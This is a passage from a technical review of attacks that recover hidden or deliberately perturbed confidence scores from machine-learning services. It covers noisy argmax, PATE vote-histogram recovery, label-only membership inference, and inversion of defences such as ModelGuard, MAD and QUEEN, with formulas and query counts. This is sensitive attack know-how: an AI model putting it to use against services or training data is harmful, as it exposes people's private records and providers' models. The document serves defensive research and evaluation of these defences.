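DynaNoise adds Gaussian noise to the logits, with a variance that depends on two parameters the provider chooses, σ₀² and λ. It then divides the noisy logits by a temperature T greater than 1, which makes the confidences more even, and applies the softmax.

Forough and Haddadi report that, on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the success rate of one membership inference attack from 63.9% to 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model's accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. That attack learned its decision rule from a similar model without the defence, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

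They do not test repeated queries. In their threat model, identical queries are forbidden or rare, and they acknowledge that averaging could approximately recover the logits. They suggest limiting queries, detecting suspicious patterns, or storing an answer and returning it when the query is repeated.

The variance formula also implies a second way to extract information, which is an inference from the formula and not a result in the paper. The spread of repeated answers reveals σ², and an attacker who knows σ₀² and λ can solve for R:

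R = (σ²/σ₀² − 1) / λ

This gives the entropy of the true scores, which some membership inference attacks use directly. In the running example, R is about 0.24. With σ₀² = 1, λ = 1 and 100 answers, estimating R from the spread has a standard error of about 0.13. Calculating R from the averaged logits has a standard error of only 0.035, so the spread adds little here.

When λ is raised to 10, the spread gives a better estimate of the risk score R than the averaged logits do. The extra noise increases the error from the averaged logits to about 0.058, but the noise also responds more strongly to R, so the spread gives R to within about 0.034.

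The temperature T offers no protection against an attacker who knows it, because multiplying the log-ratios by T undoes the division. In Forough and Haddadi's tests, changing the temperature affected attack success more than changing σ₀² or λ. Part of the measured protection may therefore depend on the attacker not correcting for T, though the experiments don't separate this effect.

*Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) explains that when noise is scaled to the sensitivity of a particular dataset, the amount of noise can leak information. The standard remedy is to make the noise level change only slowly between neighbouring datasets. Forough and Haddadi state that DynaNoise has no formal differential-privacy guarantee.

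### If the distribution is secret

Keeping the noise distribution secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can estimate it from repeated answers to the same input. The attacker can subtract the average from each answer and, with many answers, tell from the deviations whether the noise is Gaussian, Laplace or uniform, and how large it is.

If the noise is symmetric, an attacker who doesn't know its distribution loses very little. Gupta, Lee and Price use a small share of the answers to estimate the density, then apply an approximate form of maximum likelihood to the rest. For well-behaved symmetric distributions, the error approaches what is possible when the distribution is known. Wang and Gao combine midpoints between matching low and high answers, choosing the weights from the data. For every symmetric log-concave density, including the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform, their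 estimator's error is within a constant factor of the best possible with a known distribution. Without symmetry or a similar restriction, such gains over the mean are not possible in general.

The attacker can also query many inputs, each only twice. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the true score and leaves the difference between the two noise terms. Kotlarski's lemma (1967) recovers the distributions of both the true scores and the noise from such pairs. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) states that the classical version requires one noise term to have mean zero and the distributions' characteristic functions to never be zero. Uniform noise violates the second condition.

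Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, remove that condition. They assume only that the noise terms are independent of each other and of the true scores, and that the distribution of the true scores doesn't have very heavy tails. But in the worst case, the error in the estimated distribution of true scores shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a precise estimate could take a very large number of queries.

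Repeating queries cannot reveal a constant shift between the true scores and the noise. If every true score were higher by m and every noise term lower by m, the answers would be the same. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues therefore identify the score and noise distributions only up to such a shift. The attacker needs another source for the mean of the noise, or for some other fixed point such as its median.

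Shifting all logits by the same amount has no effect, because the softmax cancels it, but a shift that differs between classes changes the result. If the noise on A in the running example had a secret mean of 0.5, the averaged gap between A and B would approach 1.5 instead of 1. However, as with any fixed vector added to every output, an attacker who learns the true scores of one input can work out the shift and subtract it everywhere.

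## Recovering scores when only a noisy label is returned

A service can return only the top class and withhold the class scores. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker learns nothing by repeating the query. In the running example, where the true logits are (2, 1, 0), the service would answer A every time, just as it would for logits of (20, 1, 0).

With a noisy argmax, the service adds fresh noise to the scores on each query and returns the class with the highest noisy score, so repeated queries on the same input can return different labels. How often each label appears depends on the original scores, so an attacker can count the labels and estimate scores that a fixed label would have hidden.

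### From label frequencies to scores

Take two classes whose true scores differ by g, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each. As in the earlier calculation for ranking two classes, a single answer names the higher-scoring class with probability

p = Φ(g / (√2 σ))

The attacker observes p, the share of answers in which A comes first, and solves for the gap g. If σ is 1 and p is 76%, g is about 1.

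A label contains less information than a noisy score, but the difference can be small. In this example, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 37,800 labels, compared with 20,000 responses if the service returns the noisy logits. The number of queries needed varies much more with the amount of noise. In the table, the gap stays at 1 while σ changes.

| Noise (σ) | Share of answers naming B | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
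|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 274,000 |
| 0.45 | 5.8% | 16,400 |
| 1 | 24% | 37,800 |
| 5 | 44% | 791,000 |

With very little noise, B almost never comes first, so the attacker has to wait for rare answers. With a lot of noise, each class comes first nearly half the time, whatever the gap is. The attacker does best when σ is about 0.45 times the gap.

With K classes and true scores s₁ to s_K, the probability that the service returns class k is

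P(k) = ∫ (1/σ) φ((α − s_k)/σ) ∏_{i≠k} Φ((α − s_i)/σ) dα

Here α is the noisy score of class k. The first factor is its density, and the product is the probability that every other noisy score is lower. For logits (2, 1, 0) and σ = 1, the integral gives 73% for A, 22% for B and 5% for C.

No simple formula converts the observed label frequencies back into scores, so the attacker searches for scores that would produce those frequencies. As with the softmax, the frequencies determine the scores only up to a constant added to all of them.

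If the noise on the logits follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability of each label being returned is exactly its softmax confidence, so label frequencies estimate the confidences without any fitting. The same is true of a language model that samples each token (a word or part of a word) in proportion to its confidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to estimate token probabilities from generated text alone, giving OLMo-7B, an open language model, the same text prefix several times. The correlation between estimated and actual probabilities was 0.71 with one sample per prefix, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen.

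A deterministic label can also reveal scores if users can alter the scores. Some language-model services let users add a bias to the logit of any token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) explains that an attacker can search by bisection for the smallest bias that makes a chosen token the top token. This bias equals the gap between the chosen token's original logit and the highest logit. If the gap is between 0 and 20, finding it to within 0.01 takes 11 queries, far fewer than estimating it by counting noisy labels would take.

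### Recovering the votes in PATE

The best-studied use of a noisy argmax is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for answering queries with differential privacy. The provider splits the private training data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. For every query, each teacher votes for a class, and the service applies a noisy argmax to the vote counts. The answers often serve as labels for training another model, called the student.

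*Hot PATE* (2023) explains that each training record belongs to only one part of the data, so changing it affects at most one vote. The noise masks such small changes. The version in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) uses Gaussian noise, so the integral above applies directly, with vote counts in place of logits.

Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, use this to recover the whole vote histogram, meaning the number of votes for each class. Their attacker knows σ, which PATE treats as public, and the number of teachers. The attack has four steps:

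1. Send the same input M times and record how often each class comes back.
2. Start from a histogram of zeros and use the integral to calculate the frequencies it would produce. A sum over values within 6σ of each count approximates the integral.
3. Change the histogram by gradient descent, at first in larger steps and later by about one vote at a time, until the calculated frequencies nearly match the observed ones.
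4. Add the same amount to every count so that the total equals the number of teachers. This fixes the constant that the frequencies leave open.

They tested the attack on vote histograms that PATE's developers had published for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Both datasets have ten classes, and 250 teachers voted on each image. They drew 15 histograms from each dataset, five each from images on which the teachers agreed strongly, moderately and weakly.

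In the first experiment, σ was 40 votes, and the attacker queried until PATE's privacy budget ran out, at ε = 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN. On average, the recovered histograms assigned 11% of the votes to the wrong class for MNIST and 5% for SVHN. An attacker who assumed that all 250 teachers had voted for the winning class would have misplaced 28% and 11%, respectively. The attack therefore removed more than half of the error, but the low SVHN figure overstates the attack's success because the teachers usually agreed.

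In a second experiment, the attacker could send 10,000 queries per image, a number that someone training a student model might also need. Errors were often as low as 3%. The privacy loss from these attacks ranged from about 1 to 12, so some would have exceeded the privacy budgets of the first experiment.

### Why more noise can help the attacker

The second experiment also varied the noise, with σ set to 40, 60, 80 and 100 votes. More noise generally made the recovered histograms more accurate. In many cases it also lowered the privacy loss calculated with PATE's own accounting, even though the attack revealed more.

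One of the MNIST histograms, with 214 votes for one digit and at most 8 for any other, shows why. With σ = 40, on average fewer than ten out of 10,000 answers are another digit, too few to estimate the other nine vote counts. With σ = 100, about 3,000 are. Wang, Schuster and colleagues describe the top class as "eclipsing" the others when there is too little noise.

Adding noise helps only up to a point. Without noise, every answer is the top class, and with unlimited noise, all ten classes come up equally often regardless of the votes. On one SVHN histogram, the error was largest with almost no noise, then fell, and was moderately higher again at σ = 400. In the two-class calculation, the best noise level is about 0.45 times the gap, or 90 votes for a gap of 200. The best level will be somewhat different with ten classes, but this estimate is consistent with the finding that accuracy kept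 improving as the noise increased from 40 to 100.

### What the votes disclose about the input

A vote histogram shows how much the teachers disagreed, which can reveal something about the person whose record the attacker submits. If a group is rare in the training data, each teacher has seen only a few of its members and may have learned accidental patterns from them. Teachers therefore tend to disagree more about people from that group.

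Wang, Schuster and colleagues tested this on a dataset of about 41,000 people. They trained 250 teachers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, after removing all information about education. About 1% of the people had a PhD. The attacker guessed that a person had a PhD whenever fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed.

In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of the people the attacker flagged had a PhD. But if the rule had the same error rates in the original population, that figure would be only about 3%. The results were similar in an end-to-end test on 20 people, where the attacker first had to recover the histograms from noisy answers.

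Wang, Schuster and colleagues state that their attack does not violate differential privacy. PATE's guarantee covers the records used to train the teachers, while the attack reveals something about the record in the query. They argue that the attack still violates what users expect from a system described as private, and that the noise added for privacy makes the attack possible.

However, the attack needs fresh noise each time a query is repeated. If PATE stored its first answer and returned it for every repeat, the attacker would get only one noisy label. Wang, Schuster and colleagues point out that an attacker could try to get around this by changing the input slightly without affecting the votes. Storing answers for reuse is also impossible when cryptography hides the queries from the service.

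Some versions of PATE refuse to answer if too few teachers agree. If that check is also noisy, the refusal rate depends on the highest vote count, so the attacker could use it as another way to estimate that count.

### Membership inference from labels

The attacks on PATE and OLMo-7B send the same input repeatedly, which works only if the answers vary. Most label-only membership inference attacks instead send altered copies of the record being tested. The attacker provides the randomness, so these attacks also work on a service that always returns the same label for the same input.

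A two-class linear classifier shows the connection with noisy argmax. Suppose an input lies at distance d from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each feature, the label stays the same with probability Φ(d/σ). The attacker can therefore estimate d from how often the original label is returned, and for a linear model d is proportional to the logit. Deep networks follow this relationship only roughly, but their training records tend to lie farther from the boundary than other records.

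*Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2021; first released in 2020) describes a "sampling attack" that uses only the returned labels. The attacker makes many randomly altered copies of a record, counts the labels the model returns for them, and uses the counts in place of the confidence vector in a standard membership inference attack. The attacker chooses how strongly to alter the copies by practising on a shadow model, which they train on similar data so that they know its training records. At best, the attack did as well as one with access to the full confidence vectors.

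Rahimian and colleagues propose randomised response as a defence. The service returns the true label with a probability of 75% and otherwise picks another class at random. For ten classes, each answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 27, or about 3.3. Unlike in a noisy argmax, the probability of returning the true label doesn't depend on the scores. An attacker can recover the label by repeating one input and taking a majority vote, but can't use the frequencies to tell how close the second class was.

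### Hidden confidences and labels that still reveal membership

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, compare several attacks with a very simple one that needs a single query. This baseline, the gap attack, guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly. When half the tested records are members, its accuracy is

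1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

To do better than this baseline, they developed three attacks that use altered copies:

- The first rotates an image or shifts it by a few pixels and checks which copies keep their label. This takes as few as three queries.
- The second searches for the nearest point with a different label, which gives the distance to the decision boundary. It takes about 2,500 queries per record, at a cost of roughly $0.25.
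- The third adds random noise to the record and counts how often the label survives, as in the sampling attack.

On a CIFAR-100 model trained on 30,000 images, the gap attack was 83.5% accurate. The boundary attack was 88.0% accurate, nearly the same as an attack that used the full confidence vectors (88.1%). Combining the boundary attack with shifted images gave 89.2%.

They then tested the attacks on MemGuard, the defence that adds a computed vector to the confidences without changing the top class. The table shows the attacks' accuracy on four datasets of personal records, where guessing would give 50%. The label-only attack used 10,000 noisy copies of each record.

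| Dataset | Gap attack | Attack on confidences, no defence | Same attack with MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (hospital records) | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Adult (income data) | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

MemGuard reduced the accuracy of the attack on confidences to that of guessing, but had no effect on the label-only attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence confidence masking, because it obscures the membership signal in the confidences but leaves it in the labels. A quick way to detect the problem is to compare the attack on confidences with the gap attack, which only checks whether the label is correct. With MemGuard, the attack on confidences did worse than the gap attack, so the defence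 must have disrupted that particular attack without removing the information.

The accuracies were high partly because the models tested were trained on small datasets and strongly overfitted. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew. On the Adult dataset, where overfitting was mild, using 10,000 queries gave no improvement over the gap attack.

Only defences that changed how the model was trained consistently reduced membership inference. These were differentially private training and strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and both made the model less accurate. Differentially private training reduced accuracy much less when it started from a model already trained on other data.

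### Fewer queries per record

Later work has focused on using fewer queries and on identifying some members with high confidence. An attack's average accuracy can hide its failure to identify members confidently. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, therefore measure what share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 0.1% of members.

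One label-only attack moves an image in equal steps towards an all-white image and records when the label changes. It compares this point with the corresponding points for the same image on 256 shadow models trained without it. The comparison corrects for easily classified images, which lie far from the decision boundary even if the model has never seen them. On a CIFAR-10 model, the attack identified 2.58% of members (images in the training set) with 50 queries per image, compared with 0.17% for the 2021 boundary attack, which used about 11,000 queries per image.

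The lower count leaves out 20,000 one-time queries that the attacker uses to label data for the shadow models. The CIFAR-10 model was also heavily overfitted, with a training accuracy of 98.7% and a test accuracy of 66.2%. On a traffic-sign model whose training and test accuracy differed by only 7 percentage points, the new attack found 0.16% of members, barely more than guessing.

Other attacks send only one query per record. In *OSLO* (2024), the attacker uses their own models to craft an adversarial version of the record, then checks whether it also changes the target model's label. *XposedMIA* (2026) needs one query per record after a short calibration, but that query must return an explanation of the prediction, which many services do not offer.

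In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) train a surrogate on the target's labels for synthetic inputs, then measure boundary distances on the surrogate, which they can query without limit. They never query the target about individual records. On the Purchase, Location and Texas data, this took about as many queries as a conventional label-only attack needs to test 1% of the training records, and accuracy was within about one percentage point of an attack on the original model. Limiting repeated or similar queries would do little against this approach, because the synthetic inputs are all different. Of the defences they tested, only strong differential privacy during training had much effect.

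For language models, the attacker may see only the generated text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes PETAL, an attack that replaces the missing token probabilities with a measure of how close in meaning the model's tokens are to those of the text under test. Like the image attacks, it uses a visible quantity that rises and falls with the hidden score.

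## Recovering scores from a single perturbed answer

When repeating a query returns the same scores, the attacker has to recover the true scores from a single perturbed answer, using knowledge of the perturbation mechanism and of what confidence vectors usually look like.

### The best estimate from one answer

ModelGuard-W, one of two defences that Tang and colleagues propose, uses no randomness. Among all valid answers that keep the same top class and stay within the distortion budget ε, it picks the one that minimises

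Σₖ ŷₖ ln yₖ

where y is the true confidence vector and ŷ is the answer. This moves confidence to the classes that the model considers least likely.

In the running example, the true confidences are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). With ε = 0.4, the service can move 0.2 from one class to another, and its best choice is to move that amount from A to C. The customer receives (0.465, 0.245, 0.290), which wrongly ranks C second.

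An attacker who knows the rule can work backwards from this answer. The service moved 0.2 from the top class, A, to the least likely class, which was either B or C. The true scores were therefore either (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) or (0.665, 0.045, 0.290). The attacker knows A's true score but can't tell which vector is correct.

The best guess depends on how the attacker measures error. With squared error, let Y be the unknown true vector, r the guess, and m the average of Y over everything consistent with the answer, weighted by probability. Statisticians call m the posterior mean. Then

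E[‖r − Y‖² | ŷ] = ‖r − m‖² + E[‖Y − m‖² | ŷ]

The cross term disappears because Y − m averages to zero. The second term doesn't depend on the guess, so the attacker minimises the error by choosing r = m. The same choice also minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a surrogate.

If the two candidates are equally likely, the posterior mean is (0.665, 0.145, 0.190), with a squared error of 0.02. Picking one candidate at random gives 0.04 on average, and leaving the answer unchanged gives 0.08. If the attacker knew that the first candidate was three times as likely as the second, the estimate would move to (0.665, 0.195, 0.140). Unlike averaging repeated answers, recovering scores from one answer therefore requires a good idea of which confidence vectors are common.

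### The lookup table

Few defences are simple enough to invert by hand. Tang and colleagues' Bayes attack uses brute force instead:

1. Generate a large number of possible confidence vectors.
2. Apply the service's mechanism to each one and store the result next to the original.
3. When an answer arrives, find every stored result that lies within a small tolerance of it.
4. Average the originals of those matches.

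The average approaches the posterior mean if there are enough entries and they are drawn in realistic proportions. In the example, the matches would form two clusters, one around each candidate.

The full attack recovers the answers to all the queries together, because a defence could make one answer depend on earlier ones. But 50,000 answers with 256 classes each contain 12.8 million numbers, and no table could cover the possibilities. The partial Bayes attack is the practical version and treats each answer separately. Even a single vector with 256 entries has too many possible values, so Tang and colleagues also restrict where the candidates come from, which strongly affects their results.

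### Whether a random mechanism is equivalent to its average

Tang and colleagues leave random mechanisms out of their analysis. They argue that an attacker with unlimited queries can average the answers, which makes attacking a random mechanism p equivalent to attacking a deterministic one that returns p's average output. The attacker can then invert that average, as with the clipped noise discussed earlier.

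Averaging can throw away information, so "equivalent" is too strong. Suppose a service reports the top confidence correctly but swaps the other two in a random half of its answers. In the running example, it returns (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) or (0.665, 0.090, 0.245), which average to (0.665, 0.1675, 0.1675). The average would be the same if B and C had equal confidences. But the individual answers show that the two lower confidences are 0.245 and 0.090, leaving only their order unknown. The spread of the answers can also be informative, as it was for DynaNoise, which adds more noise to confident predictions.

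Leaving out random mechanisms is still reasonable against an attacker who can repeat a query without limit, because the mistake overstates how well they protect the scores. The full set of answers contains at least as much information as its average. The averaged mechanism meets all three of Tang and colleagues' constraints whenever the random one does, because averaging valid vectors with the same top class gives another valid vector with that top class, and averaging cannot push the distortion over the budget. So for any random mechanism, the deterministic one that returns its average answer protects the scores at least as well against this attacker.

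The argument requires fresh noise, and it ignores the cost of the repeated queries.

### Training a network to undo the defence

To build a lookup table, the attacker must know the mechanism. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that can also identify it. The attacker trains shadow models on public data, and so knows their true scores, then applies various known defences to those scores to get pairs of clean and perturbed answers. With these pairs, the attacker trains one set of networks to recognise each defence from its outputs and a generative model to turn perturbed answers back into clean ones.

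If the second network is trained to minimise squared error, it approximates the posterior mean for the scores that the shadow models produce. Its estimates may be poor if the target model's scores are distributed differently.

The journal version, *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024), reports that recovery improved surrogate accuracy by up to 82.42% in tests on five datasets and four defences. It also reports promising results against unknown defences on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

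*BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to encoders, which return a long list of features instead of class scores. For each defence, the attacker trains a detector, with over 99% accuracy, and a network that restores the features. If a detector recognises its defence in an answer, the matching network restores the features before the attacker trains the surrogate on them. Recovery raised surrogate accuracy by up to 24.63%. The attack is designed for defences the attacker has already rebuilt, although Ren and colleagues report that it also works against some others.

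### Results on Caltech256 and CUB200

Tang and colleagues tested recovery against two older defences as well as their own. The reverse sigmoid, from *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018), changes each confidence by a fixed formula:

ŷₖ = α [yₖ − β (s(γ s⁻¹(yₖ)) − ½)]

Here s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β and γ control the strength, and α rescales the result so that it sums to one. Before rescaling, the formula lowers confidences above one half and raises those below it. With 256 classes and β = 0.008, the setting used in the tests, it changes a completely certain prediction by giving 0.004 to each of the other 255 classes. After rescaling, the top confidence falls from 1 to about 0.49, a distortion of 1.01.

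The other defence, MAD (maximizing angular deviation), targets the surrogate's training. Each answer the surrogate trains on pushes its parameters in some direction. MAD chooses the permitted answer whose direction makes the largest angle with the one the true scores would give. The service doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, so it calculates these directions on a randomly initialised network.

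The target models classified photographs into 256 kinds of object (Caltech256, 85.7% accuracy) and 200 species of bird (CUB200, 82.2% accuracy). The attacker sent 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. Reverse sigmoid, MAD and both versions of ModelGuard had a distortion limit of about 1.0 and kept the top class unchanged. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy.

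| Defence | Caltech256, no recovery | Caltech256, D-DAE | Caltech256, partial Bayes | CUB200, no recovery | CUB200, D-DAE | CUB200, partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 80.8% | 82.8% | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 80.2% | 82.8% | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 51.0% | 80.8% | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
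| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 75.2% | 81.8% | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |
| Top class only | 72.5% | 73.2% | 68.3% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 33.8% |

MAD lowered the surrogate's accuracy on Caltech256 by 16.8 points, and the partial Bayes attack regained all but 0.2 points. The reverse sigmoid failed just as completely. Among the defences that returned scores, only ModelGuard-S, the second of Tang and colleagues' defences, resisted the attack. In further tests with distortion limits from 0.25 to 2, the others resisted partial Bayes only when the limit was above about 1.5.

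### An attack that starts from the true scores

The partial Bayes results depend on the true confidence vectors, which a real attacker doesn't have, since they are what the attack is meant to recover. Tang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they filled the lookup table by drawing 20 random candidates around the true vector of each of the 50,000 queries, for a total of one million.

The candidates were also very close to the truth. They came from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over confidence vectors, with a precision of eight times the number of classes. For Caltech256, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a candidate and the true vector is therefore no more than about 0.022. Tang and colleagues point out that the attacker still doesn't know which true vector belongs to which image, and that they kept the precision low to avoid candidates too close to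 the truth. But the attacker only has to find the right one of 50,000 small neighbourhoods, and any point in it is an excellent estimate.

In the running example, a table containing only candidates near (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) would leave out the cluster around (0.665, 0.045, 0.290). The attack would then return almost exactly the right answer, even though the perturbed scores don't determine which cluster is correct. In the experiment, candidates for other images could produce some false matches, but the table always included candidates near the correct scores.

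The partial Bayes figures therefore estimate what an attacker could do with an unusually good table, not what a realistic attack would achieve. They are also not a strict upper limit, because the table is finite and the attack sometimes does worse than simpler ones. On Caltech256, for example, the attack lowered the accuracy of a surrogate trained on plain labels from 72.5% to 68.3%.

D-DAE's results better show what has been achieved without the true scores, although in these tests the attacker was told which defence was in use. D-DAE regained 83% of the accuracy that the attacker had lost to MAD on Caltech256, so MAD's failure there doesn't depend on the privileged table. On CUB200, D-DAE regained only about half.

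The success of an attack on ModelGuard-W depends heavily on the privileged table. D-DAE did worse than using the answers as they were. Without the table, the best attack was to discard the scores and train on the top classes alone, which gave 72.5% on Caltech256 and 49.1% on CUB200. Against ModelGuard-S, the best results without the table were higher, at 74.3% and 53.0%. Tang and colleagues recommend ModelGuard-S because a defender should plan for strong attackers, which is sensible, but their experiments don't show that a realistic attacker can defeat ModelGuard-W.

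Tang and colleagues also trained D-DAE's restoring network on the lookup table instead of on the shadow models' scores. This raised the surrogate's accuracy against ModelGuard-W on Caltech256 from 51.0% to 73.2%. Better knowledge of the score distribution evidently helped there, but the same change made the attack worse on CIFAR-10. An attacker might improve the table by training a first surrogate and using its predictions as the centres for new candidates, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

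The ranking of the defences also depends on the images the attacker sends. In a second set of tests, the attacker started with 1,000 real images and generated the rest by using the surrogate to alter them. Without a defence, the surrogate reached 63.2% accuracy on Caltech256. The best attack reached 43.3% against ModelGuard-S, 36.3% against MAD and 29.9% against ModelGuard-W. Misleading answers may do more damage here because a poor surrogate also generates poor queries. Attackers with plenty of real images remain the greater threat, since they did much better overall.

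### Why quantisation is hard to undo

ModelGuard-S uses quantisation, which means giving the same answer for a whole region of true scores. It keeps a separate list of reference vectors, called centroids, for each top class. For each query, it returns the first centroid on the list for that query's top class that lies within the distortion budget of the true vector. If none does, it adds the true vector to the end of the list and returns it.

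The attacker can't use the answer to distinguish between true score vectors in the same region. The best estimate is the average of the region, and repeating the query doesn't improve it.

The order of the list matters because the service adds centroids over time. If it always returned the nearest centroid, a new one could change the answer to an old query, which would show that the true vector lies near a boundary. Tang and colleagues tested this version by sending the same 50,000 images twice. On Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the old and new answers reduced the mean recovery error for those images from 0.300 to 0.193. ModelGuard-S avoids this by returning the first suitable centroid in the list, which stays the same when the service appends new ones.

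The rule has a small leak, which follows from the algorithm but which Tang and colleagues do not discuss. When a true vector becomes a new centroid, the algorithm returns it undistorted. An attacker who is the only user can recognise these exact answers because each one is appearing for the first time. With a budget of 1.5, new centroids became rare after about 4,000 queries, so most answers in a large attack would not be exact.

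### The entropy bound

Tang and colleagues justify quantisation with a lower bound on the recovery error. For N queries with C classes each, every recovery function r satisfies

E‖r(Ŷ) − Y‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) · exp(2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC)

Here h(Y | Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the true scores Y remain after the attacker sees the answers Ŷ. The proof starts from the posterior mean, whose expected squared error is the total variance of the true scores given the answers. A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so high entropy requires a large covariance determinant. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives a lower bound on the total variance.

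Confidences sum to one, so any one of them follows from the rest, and a vector of C confidences has no density in C dimensions. Its entropy in the formula is therefore minus infinity, which reduces the bound as stated to zero. The fix is to measure entropy and error within the space of vectors that sum to one, which has C − 1 dimensions per query instead of C.

Rounding gives a simple test of the corrected version. In the running example, rounding to one decimal returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If every true vector that rounds to this answer is equally likely, the answer is the posterior mean, because these vectors form a hexagon centred on it. The attacker therefore can't get the expected squared error below 0.0021, which is a typical error of about 0.026 per class. The bound is 0.0015.

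Tang and colleagues' proof shows that the Bayes attack reaches the bound only if the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, although their conference slides state that the attack reaches it. In the rounding example, the unavoidable error is over a third higher than the bound. The bound can also be zero when a defence leaves real uncertainty. The ModelGuard-W answer (0.465, 0.245, 0.290) left two possible vectors and an unavoidable error of 0.02, but the bound is zero because two isolated points have an entropy of minus infinity.

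High remaining entropy means that precise recovery is impossible on average, but low entropy doesn't guarantee that recovery is possible. The bound applies only to errors in the scores and doesn't limit the surrogate's accuracy. Calculating it for a deployed model would require the distribution of the model's true scores. Tang and colleagues use the bound to motivate their design and don't give a numerical guarantee. In their experiments, as predicted, the attacker recovered the scores more accurately and trained better surrogates when there were more centroids and therefore smaller regions.

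Rounding to one decimal also quantises the scores, but it protected them poorly in the tests. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed grid, which creates too many regions and leaves too much information in the answers.

### Comparison with returning only the top class

Returning only the top class is the coarsest quantisation that keeps the top class correct, since it has one region per class. Any defence that keeps the top class correct has limited effect, because an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels. On Caltech256, training on labels gives 72.5% accuracy, compared with 83.0% from the true scores, so such a defence can lower accuracy by at most 10.5 points. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, labels give 83.5% and true scores 87.3%, so hiding or distorting the scores makes little difference.

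The strongest attack on labels averaged the answers for randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. It reached 75.8% on Caltech256 and 53.3% on CUB200. The strongest attacks on ModelGuard-S reached 75.2% and 55.6%, so the two defences offer similar protection.

The advantage of ModelGuard-S is that customers still get usable scores. Customers commonly use scores to spot images unlike anything in the training data, because such images tend to have a lower top confidence. Tang and colleagues measured how often a familiar image had a higher top confidence than an unfamiliar one. With ModelGuard-S, this happened at least 80% of the time for distortion budgets up to 0.75, and in most cases more than 70% of the time for budgets up to 1.5. Labels alone always give 50%, the same as guessing. A provider whose customers only need the predicted class gains little from the more complicated method.

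### How later defences fare

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) propose a defence that starts to distort the answers substantially once a user's queries have covered too much of a class. The distortion is meant to make the surrogate learn in the wrong direction. In standard training, the correction to the surrogate's logits is proportional to h − t, where h is the surrogate's current confidence vector and t is the answer it trains on. If the service returns t = 2h − y instead of the true scores y, the correction becomes proportional to y − h, the reverse of the h − y that the true scores would give. The defence estimates h by averaging the outputs of several models of its own, then adjusts 2h − y to make it a valid confidence vector.

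If the surrogate in the running example predicted (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the answer would be (0.135, 0.355, 0.510), which ranks C first. QUEEN can therefore change the top class, and it lowered the accuracy of the Caltech256 service from 86.8% to 83.2%.

Surrogates trained directly on QUEEN's answers were no more accurate than guessing, at 0.39% on Caltech256 and 10% on CIFAR-10. Training on the labels alone gave 69.4% and 81.2%, and the partial Bayes attack reached 72.4% and 84.2%, compared with 83.6% and 87.4% without a defence. QUEEN therefore reduces surrogates to guessing only when the attacker trains on the perturbed scores as given. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has limited effect if the attacker can restore the correct top class.

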